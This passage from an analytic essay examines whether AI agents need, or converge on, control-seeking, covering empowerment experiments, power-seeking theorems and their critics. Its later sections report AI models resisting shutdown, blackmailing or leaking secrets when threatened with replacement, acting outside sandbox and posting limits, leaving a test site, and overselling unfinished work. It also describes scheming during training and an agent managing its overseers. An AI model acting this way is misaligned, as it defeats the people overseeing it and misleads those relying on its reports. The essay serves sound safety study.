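where p(S₊) is how often the agent has ended up in the later state before. The first part is high when many different futures could follow. The second is high when those futures are familiar, so the agent doesn't get extra reward for places it has never seen. Averaged over everything the agent does, the total equals *minus* the mutual information between its present situation and action and its later state. An agent rewarded for empowerment looks for places where its choices settle the future, while this one prefers moves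 that leave the future open. What the two have in common is that both favour places from which many futures can follow, which may be why both do well in Crafter.

In a U-shaped maze, a simulated humanoid trained with the curiosity reward learned to jump over the wall. None of the other methods in the comparison produced this behaviour.

Crafter is only one game, and the ranking of intrinsic rewards can change with the environment. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, in randomly generated mazes. Most mazes had 100 locations, some of them grouped into rooms. Some rooms were easy to fall into, some had one-way exits to distant places, and in some the agent's movements were partly random. The agents started with no map and explored for 2,000 steps.

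Agents rewarded for information gain were usually the best at finding every location and learning an accurate map. Those rewarded for novelty visited all locations most evenly. Agents rewarded for empowerment did poorly in every kind of maze.

This happened because the agents had to estimate their empowerment from what they had learned so far. Before an agent tries an action, its model assigns equal probability to all 100 locations as the result. A place with four untried actions therefore gets an estimate of zero bits, because the model predicts the same outcome for each action. If the agent then tries each action once and ends up in four different locations, the formula the researchers use to update the map raises the estimate to only 0.92 bits, although the true value is 2. A place the agent knows well will look better than one it hasn't explored, so the agent stays where it is. When the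 researchers supplied the true map, the same agents spent most of their time in the rooms with many exits, as the theory predicts.

Gruaz and colleagues call this version of the reward "naive" empowerment and stress that, despite these poor results, empowerment may still be useful for purposes other than exploration. The inventors of empowerment usually assumed the agent already had an accurate model. But an open-ended learner doesn't start with one, so the poor results matter for the claim that such a learner needs this drive.

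One of their tests closely matches the argument for keeping options open. After an agent had explored a maze freely for 2,000 steps, the researchers placed a reward somewhere in it and told the agent the reward's location. The agent then had to get there using its own map. No agent could have prepared specifically for this task, and those that had sought information did best. Across 135 types of maze, a mixture of information gain and novelty came close to the best performance in all the tests.

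### When a control reward helps

No mistake in the mazes was fatal. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested agents on a grid where lava ends the episode and slippery ice makes movement unpredictable. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to learn its random effects and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting position, so it never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid, avoided uncontrollable areas once it had recognised them, and made more discoveries per death than either of the others.

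The researchers also trained a more sophisticated agent that had to learn its own description of the world from images. It trained first with only intrinsic rewards, then in new layouts with only task rewards. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable worlds, while empowerment was better for worlds with random movement. In the predictable worlds, the agent rewarded for empowerment settled into what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", far from walls and lava. When obstacles moved at random, it had to keep moving to stay in control, and it learned more. Combining empowerment with information gain generally worked at least as well as either reward alone.

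An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of the size of these differences when the agent has a task as well. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, used small grid worlds in which the agent gets a task reward only when it finishes. Their "empowerment-inspired" reward was the difference between two prediction errors, one from a model that knew the agent's last action and one from a model that didn't. A large difference means that the action mattered. The table gives the average number of steps before each agent mastered the task, over ten runs:

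| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity reward | Empowerment-inspired reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get to the third of three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Fetch a key from one room to open another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The empowerment-inspired reward gave a tenfold improvement on the first task, but curiosity was twice as good. The differences on the second task weren't statistically significant. The empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest on the third, by a small margin. Massari and colleagues counted a run that never succeeded as ten million steps, so a few failures can change an average considerably.

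Together, these experiments support a limited version of the advantage claim. A control reward helps agents that can already predict their world fairly well, particularly if that world is dangerous or unreliable. An agent that still has to learn how its world works needs something else to make it explore. This agrees with Cannell's view that curiosity comes first, and with the fact that the Crafter agents needed early encouragement to explore.

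### Language models as a test of necessity

The most generally competent systems of 2026 are language models, not agents trained in mazes or games. The same model can write software, explain a contract and operate a web browser without separate training for each request.

Language models are first trained to predict text. The model estimates what comes next in a passage, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. The model's predictions don't change the passage, so it has nothing to control. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for doing tasks well.

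In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published one of the more detailed accounts of this second stage, for its model R1. It describes rewards for correct answers to math and programming problems, for setting out the reasoning in the required format, and for keeping to one language. Other rewards came from models trained on people's preferences. None of them rewarded R1 for having more options. The companies with the most capable models disclose much less, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them has tried a control reward. But the method DeepSeek published is enough to produce a system that does well on a very wide range of tasks.

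This is strong evidence against the claim that engineers must reward control to get general competence, which is the version of necessity that matters most to them. It is weaker evidence about what the trained models value. A network can acquire a motive that was never directly rewarded, as Alex Turner expects to happen with power, and a list of rewards can't show whether it has.

Someone who thinks a drive toward control is necessary could also say that a language model isn't an open-ended learner, because engineers choose its tasks and its parameters normally stop changing when training ends. That is a fair restriction, but the claim would then be about learners that keep acquiring abilities without anyone setting their tasks, rather than about general competence, which language models have to a considerable degree.

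### Measured control in language agents

Even if nobody rewards language models for control, the better ones may have more of it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured this by adapting the method of Myers and his co-authors to written records of what an agent saw and did. For each step, their program estimates how likely a later observation was, both with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The average of

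log₂ ( P(later observation | current observation, action) / P(later observation | current observation) )

is the agent's effective empowerment. In two text-based puzzles small enough for exact calculation, the estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the true values.

The researchers then measured four models on copies of working websites, and three sizes of one of them, Qwen2.5, on simulated customer service. They compared measured control with a task score that gives more credit for finishing quickly:

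| Setting | How measured control related to the task score |
| --- | --- |
| Code-hosting site, discussion forum, shop administration | Rose with it (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) |
| Online shop | No clear relationship |
| Airline customer service | Rose with it, from 0.59 for the smallest model to 0.74 for the largest |
| Retail customer service | Fell as the score rose |

Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. In retail customer service, every model failed more than 90% of the time. The smaller models invented a variety of invalid commands and got varied error messages back, which the program counted as control. On the forum, one model scored high partly because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. Both are language-agent versions of Belikov's switch, since the agent affects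 a lot that has nothing to do with its task.

When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, the model's measured control in a grid puzzle fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its performance also fell.

Even where the correlation is high, it doesn't show that control made the agents successful or that they wanted it. The researchers gave the agents many different goals, and Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors proved that any agent that reliably reaches many goals must have a minimum amount of control, whatever it values. An agent trained only to finish tasks would show the same correlation as one that valued control for its own sake.

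A test with a locked website is a particularly clear example of control as a means to an end. The researchers changed the shop administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do anything useful. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed to log in on 137 of 182 attempts. Measured control rose sharply when the agent entered valid details. The agent gained access because the task required it, and it needed no separate reward for that step.

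### Did language models inherit human exploration?

One defence of the claim that a drive toward control is necessary is that language models learn from an enormous record of what people have tried, built and found out. If people explored because they wanted control, then that drive helped produce the record, and the models' competence depends on it.

The case for a control drive depends on the claim that people learn because they have one. Experiments with children don't establish this, since curiosity or the pursuit of particular goals could also explain most of the results. Even if the claim is true, an engineer doesn't need to give a machine the same drive if the machine can learn from what people have already recorded.

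A model can inherit the ability to explore, as well as the results of exploration. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained a network entirely by imitation. It copied an expert that first experimented on a small system of causes and effects, then used what it had found to reach a goal. The network never chose its own actions during training. When the researchers let it act, it experimented on systems with causal links it hadn't seen before, and used the results. It had learned a strategy for gaining control without any reward for control. The expert's experiments were in the training data, however, so the study supports the idea that a learner can inherit this strategy, and weakens the idea that every learner needs its own drive toward control.

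In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its only reward was for winning. It may well have learned to keep its options open on the board, but as a means to winning. The program shows that a learner can go beyond human knowledge without a control reward. But because Go has fixed rules and one unchanging goal, it doesn't show that a learner can become generally competent that way.

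For language agents, the evidence from new situations is mixed. GPT-4o found the hidden password on a website that the researchers had altered, which took more than remembering the original site. But agents lost control when the researchers added boxes to a grid puzzle or disks to the Tower of Hanoi without changing the rules. The agents' effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, and their task scores fell too. Song and her co-authors expect that a person who understood the rules would lose less. The drop could mean that what the models had inherited didn't generalize to larger puzzles, or just that they were poor at long plans. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

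The inheritance defence is strongest for a learner with no useful human record and no tasks, because it would have to collect all its own experience and could not get started through text prediction or task rewards. But the agents in the random mazes were also in this position, and a reward for control kept them near their starting point, while a reward for a mixture of novelty and information gain led them to explore.

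## Does control-seeking appear when nobody rewards it?

DeepSeek trained R1 without rewarding it for having options. According to the convergence claim, systems trained this way will seek control anyway. If they do, leaving out a control reward removes only part of the hazard. Supporters of the claim have proved theorems about which actions suit most goals, and since 2025 researchers have looked for control-seeking in language models.

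### Counting goals

Suppose a robot must press one of two buttons. The left one switches it off for good, and the right one takes it to a junction where it can choose any of three places to stay. Nobody knows what the robot values, so suppose it assigns the values 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four end states, with every assignment equally likely. The off state gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible assignments, and one of the three places gets it in the other 18. A robot that cares only about where it ends up will therefore press the right button under three-quarters of these goals, even if it places no value on survival or on having options.

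*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at a major conference in 2021) proved a general version of this for worlds with a finite number of states. The proof swaps values between states. If a goal favours the left button, exchanging the value of the off state with the value of one of the three places produces a goal that favours the right button. Different goals remain different after the swap, so at least as many goals favour the right button as the left. "Most goals" here means most of the ways to rearrange one goal's values among the states. The theorem applies when the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow the other.

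They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over goals of ( V*(s) − R(s) )

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. If each end state's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5 and the junction has 0.75. These match the averages for an agent that can reach one outcome or three and learns their values later. Unlike empowerment, power depends on which goals one averages over.

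Shutdown is the main application. Designers usually model it as a state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many other states where the agent could settle. Avoiding shutdown is then the best choice under most goals for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player who turns away from a ghost can still reach thousands of endings, instead of the single one that follows from running into it.

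The result depends on how much the agent values future states. An agent that cares only about its next state would compare the off state with the junction, and if it knows nothing that distinguishes them, each is better under half of the goals. The action that leads to more power is also not always the better choice. In one example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an action leads to more power than the alternative (0.75 against 0.67) but is the best choice for only one goal in three. Power is an average over goals, so an action can lead to more power by being much better for a few goals and slightly worse for the rest.

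Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of their world, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than pick them at random. Their definition of power-seeking is broad enough to include a robot that only walks to the junction. They conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it.

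### From perfect agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and ask instead whether changing a setting, such as its reward, could redirect it. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. With one off state and three places to stay, n is 3, which again gives three goals in four that avoid the off state.

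Their test covers many kinds of agents. An agent that picks an ending at random passes, and so does one that tries each action several times and then sticks with whichever earned the most reward. A program that always presses the left button fails, because changing the reward doesn't change what it does. An agent can "seek" in this sense without wanting anything. The random agent, for example, survives two times in three when one ending is fatal and two are safe.

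The paper also suggests why the tendency had not yet caused trouble. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old adventure game, the first room contains a key and a later room contains a sword. An agent that earns more for the key can stay in the first room, while one that earns more for the sword has to leave. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could get it to the sword. An algorithm that explores better can learn to get whichever item earns more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as learning algorithms improve, they become easier to redirect by changing the reward, and so show the tendency more strongly. If they are right, the fact that weak agents are harmless is poor evidence that strong ones will be.

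*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the effect of training, starting from the fact that an agent's behaviour in training usually fits several goals. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour in training had fitted both "get the coin" and "get to the end".

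Krakovna and Kramar suppose that a trained agent picks up, at random, one of the goals that fit its training data, then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The agent receives the off state's reward only once, but a state it can keep returning to gives a reward each time. Shutdown can therefore be the best choice only if the off state is worth more than any of these recurring states. Swapping the off state's value with that of a recurring state then produces a goal for which carrying on is better. The swap doesn't affect the situations seen in training, so the new goal fits the training data just as well. With n recurring states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is three in four when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

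This requires strong assumptions, which the paper lists. The agent must have learned a goal, and every compatible goal must be equally likely. Rewards must never be negative, so no future is bad enough to make the agent prefer an early end. The agent must also care a great deal about the distant future, and nothing it could reach from its new situation can have appeared in training. That last condition matters in practice because if developers train an agent on being switched off, in situations like those it will meet later, the swaps can no longer be made freely and the proof no longer applies.

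Turner came to doubt how much the theorems reveal about trained systems. The 2022 paper already warns in a footnote that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward afterwards. He later said that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the original paper, because it might mislead people into thinking optimal policies help predict what training produces. His worry about agents that want power for its own sake rests on a different argument, about which habits training strengthens.

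### Biases without guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, then asks which choices those desires would make rational. If the agent faces a single choice between two actions, with no later decisions, each action is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the actions are. For example, acquiring a factory is no more likely to be the better choice than leaving it alone.

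With more options, or with later choices to come, he finds three biases:

- The agent somewhat favours actions whose results it can predict. In his illustration with three actions, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- It tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly end up with one of the prizes. There are three possible outcomes, and two of them require keeping its desires, so it keeps them two times in three.
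- It favours actions that lead to more choices. If it can take today's prize or wait for any of four later ones, it waits four times in five.

The last of these is the pattern that Turner and his co-authors found. But Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power. His counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. At each turn the agent can either stop and live, or play and take a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for at most ten turns. Of its eleven possible plans, one stops immediately and ten begin by playing, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan has a ten-in-eleven chance of playing on the first turn. It favours the option that leads to more choices, even though that option could kill it.

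He also points out that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number up to a billion favour round ones, but any one person is still unlikely to pick 500,000,000. A bias towards some dangerous action could likewise be real and still leave the action improbable.

Much of the disagreement with the theorems comes from what the agent is allowed to care about. In the two-button example it cared only about its final state, but Gallow lets it also care about how it got there. An agent that loves calculating digits of π might prefer not to stop to gather computers, even if they would let it calculate more digits in the end. Some goals are also urgent. A robot that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and accumulate resources. The theorems can represent such preferences by adding the agent's history to the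 description of each state, but the copies of one set of options inside another then become harder to find.

Random desires are also a strange model of a trained system. Gallow assumes them only because they are a premise of the argument he is criticising, and he concludes that the real question is what desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any. His result therefore weakens a general argument for alarm more than it supports reassurance about a particular system.

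Even his support for goal preservation is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. At an earlier step, the convergence argument depends on the claim that some actions "promote" most goals. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers two accounts of what promoting a goal is and doubts that either can support the dangerous version of the argument.

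### When options can't be ranked

Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. He compares positions by the sets of gambles they make available, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every gamble another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If it extends the set of available gambles in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it and accept at least a small risk to reach it. Staying alive roughly fits this pattern, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore. Money fits less exactly, but it helps with many things.

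In real choices, gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome would prefer the first position, while an agent that only wants to bring one about would prefer the second.

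| What the agent values | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can boost one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| One outcome is good, three are bad | 33% | 50% |

Which of the two positions is more powerful depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the single thing it cares about.

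The problem shrinks as power becomes absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever it wanted, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. So convergence predicts most about an agent with a real chance of taking over, and much less about one among many rivals, for which seeking power uses up resources and may end badly. This makes it harder to learn from small experiments, because the theory predicts least about the agents that can be tested safely.

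Tarsney adds that one agent's power in this sense needn't reduce anyone else's. If friends ordering pizza would each accept whatever another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates the claim that power would be useful to agents from the claim that they will pursue it. He adds a third claim, that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and fears of catastrophe depend on this one. Many people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because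 he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

He also attacks the counting. Suppose designers replace the off state with a large network of harmless internal states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most goals now favour going to sleep:

| Ways to end up after switching off | Ways to end up after staying on | Share of goals that favour staying on |
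| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 297 | 99 | 25% |

Either Dreamland is an easy fix for control-seeking, or a sensible agent would value all ways of counting sheep equally because they are so similar. Thorstad finds the second reply reasonable. But it relies on claims about what the agent cares about rather than on counting states, and the theorems contain no such claims.

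This seems to me the strongest objection to the percentages, which depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It is a weaker objection to the observation that a machine can't deliver a parcel after someone has switched it off.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a trained agent by rearranging goals. The fact that someone who helps an old lady across the road could have had the opposite values and robbed her doesn't mean that he nearly did. Language models learn a good deal about morality from human writing, and when Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the crudest stories about literal-minded machines, but weak evidence about conduct, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else during a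 long task.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to rebuild the argument without counting goals. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if nobody overrides it, and a 5% chance of being overridden first, so its overall chance is 85.5%. Whatever the goal is, the agent would gain up to 4.5 percentage points by making the override less likely. Clark limits the claim to agents that treat their goal as settled, meaning they don't expect an override to correct any mistake in the goal or in how they pursue it. An agent that is unsure of itself may value the override, because the people overriding it may know better.

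On this account, concern for human welfare isn't complete protection. An agent with that concern has no reason to destroy humanity, but it could still gain from managing the few people who could stop it. If 1,000 overseers act on behalf of eight billion people, and the agent weighs everyone's welfare equally, the overseers' welfare makes up only about one eight-millionth of the total. The agent might not need to harm them if it can persuade them or make itself indispensable.

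Clark concedes to Gallow that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction. The agent in the example will do nothing if reducing the risk of an override means giving up more than 4.5 points. So the theory supports only the conclusion that many goals give an agent *some* reason to keep control, even if nobody rewards it. How strong that reason is and whether other values outweigh it depend on the system and can't be worked out from the definition of a goal.

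### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Training can teach a system to respect limits, or it can reward the system for getting results by whatever means worked. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how the second could happen unnoticed. A system with undesirable long-term goals behaves well in training because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns a high reward, which strengthens the goals behind it. After training ends, the system pursues those goals more openly. In 2022 this was a forecast about systems that didn't yet exist.

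In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues tested language models on written scenarios in which a model had a goal, such as making money, and could respond by copying itself, gathering resources or deceiving people. Models that developers had trained heavily with reinforcement learning to solve problems chose these steps more often than models trained mainly to give answers that people like. This fits the idea that rewarding results encourages instrumental behaviour. But the models also differed in their data and in how well they planned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A model's written answer to a scenario also may not match what it would do if it could act.

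Nearly all of these steps were means to the assigned goal. A model that copies itself to earn more money has overstepped, but nothing in the scenario suggests it would copy itself if nobody had asked it to earn money.

### Models that resisted being stopped

Shutdown experiments come closer to testing motives. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, and much more often without that instruction.

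Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept being shut down. When the researchers added a sentence making clear that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it. That sentence should have had much less effect on a system that wanted to stay on for its own sake, so this suggests that the models had interfered in order to finish the task.

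In Palisade's later experiments, which tested a wider set of models, clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't always end it. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again. A temporary shutdown would also leave the maths problems unfinished, so concern for the task can't easily explain the difference. One explanation is that the models place some value on continuing to exist. Another is that the warning calls up stories in which machines fight for survival, and the models continue the story, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

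Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a harsher test the same year. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as agents with access to company email. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, which is what instrumental convergence predicts. Some also did so when they were threatened with replacement but had no conflict over goals. That looks more like self-preservation for its own sake, though a model might reason that it can't finish its work once replaced.

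The researchers designed these scenarios with few harmless ways out, so the results show what models can do under pressure, not how often they do it in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether the models took the situation seriously. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was a test. This makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as play-acting, but it also means that a model's good conduct in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

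### Models at work

By 2026, some evidence came from agents doing real jobs. OpenAI reported on a model that could pursue an objective for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment where a developer lets an agent work. The newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

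In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public website.

Here control served the task. The submission completed the contest as its organisers had described it, and it left the model with no lasting resources or extra options. It was still power-seeking in the sense that matters for safety, because the model exceeded a limit that OpenAI had set for the job. An agent with no drive toward control can still be dangerous in this way if it prioritises finishing the task over staying within its permissions.

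The contrast with earlier models fits Turner and Tadepalli's guess that the tendency grows with ability, since a model that gives up at the first obstacle never finds out what lies beyond it. But the new model's persistence may also come directly from training on long tasks, where only runs that kept going earned a reward. If so, the developers had rewarded the behaviour without calling it control.

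OpenAI also described a model that prepared for a restart, and didn't class this as misalignment. That judgement is defensible, because an agent that makes sure it can resume has accepted the restart and is taking the same precaution as a careful employee before a computer update. The early steps of an attempt to survive can look identical to those of a harmless precaution, but the preparation would mean something else if the agent continued it after its task was over, hid it, or used it to undo a decision to shut it down permanently.

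Most everyday misbehaviour seems to have little to do with control. Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based largely on long and difficult jobs given to Anthropic's models, describes sloppy work that the models then oversell. It attributes this to a drive to appear successful, which models may have learned in training environments that rewarded work for looking finished. A model with this drive would try to persuade its user that a job is done rather than acquire the means to do it. The drive could lead to power-seeking if controlling the evaluation became the easiest way to look successful, but a confident summary can also satisfy it.

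### Power-seeking that serves no plan

The critics of convergence mostly ask what a rational agent would do. Gallow weighs the benefits against the drawbacks, Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected value, and Thorstad points out that it may care about other things. But training may also produce power-seeking that isn't part of any plan, and an agent could then take control in situations where a rational agent with the same interests would not.

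Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of software jobs, and asking for broad access at the start saves time in most of them. Training strengthens the habit of asking. The agent may then request the same access when it only has to correct one typo, and never use it. It asks because asking usually came before a reward, not because it is working towards some distant goal. It may not value access in general either, since it wouldn't go out of its way to get it.

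Habits of this kind fall between seeking control as a means and seeking it as an end. They resemble Turner's conjecture about agents that want power for its own sake, but an agent can have them without wanting anything across different situations. They are also easier to correct in one respect, because an agent without a plan has no reason to hide them during tests. Developers who look for unused permissions should therefore find these habits. It is harder to say what happens when many such agents work together, or when an agent with a real aim already holds access that it acquired for no reason.

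To prevent the habit, developers would have to penalize unneeded access during training, or include enough jobs in which asking for less access works just as well. Either way, the agent could keep the control it needs for its work. In the two-button example, developers would teach the robot where it may stay and when to press the left button, then check that it still behaves this way in rooms it has never seen.
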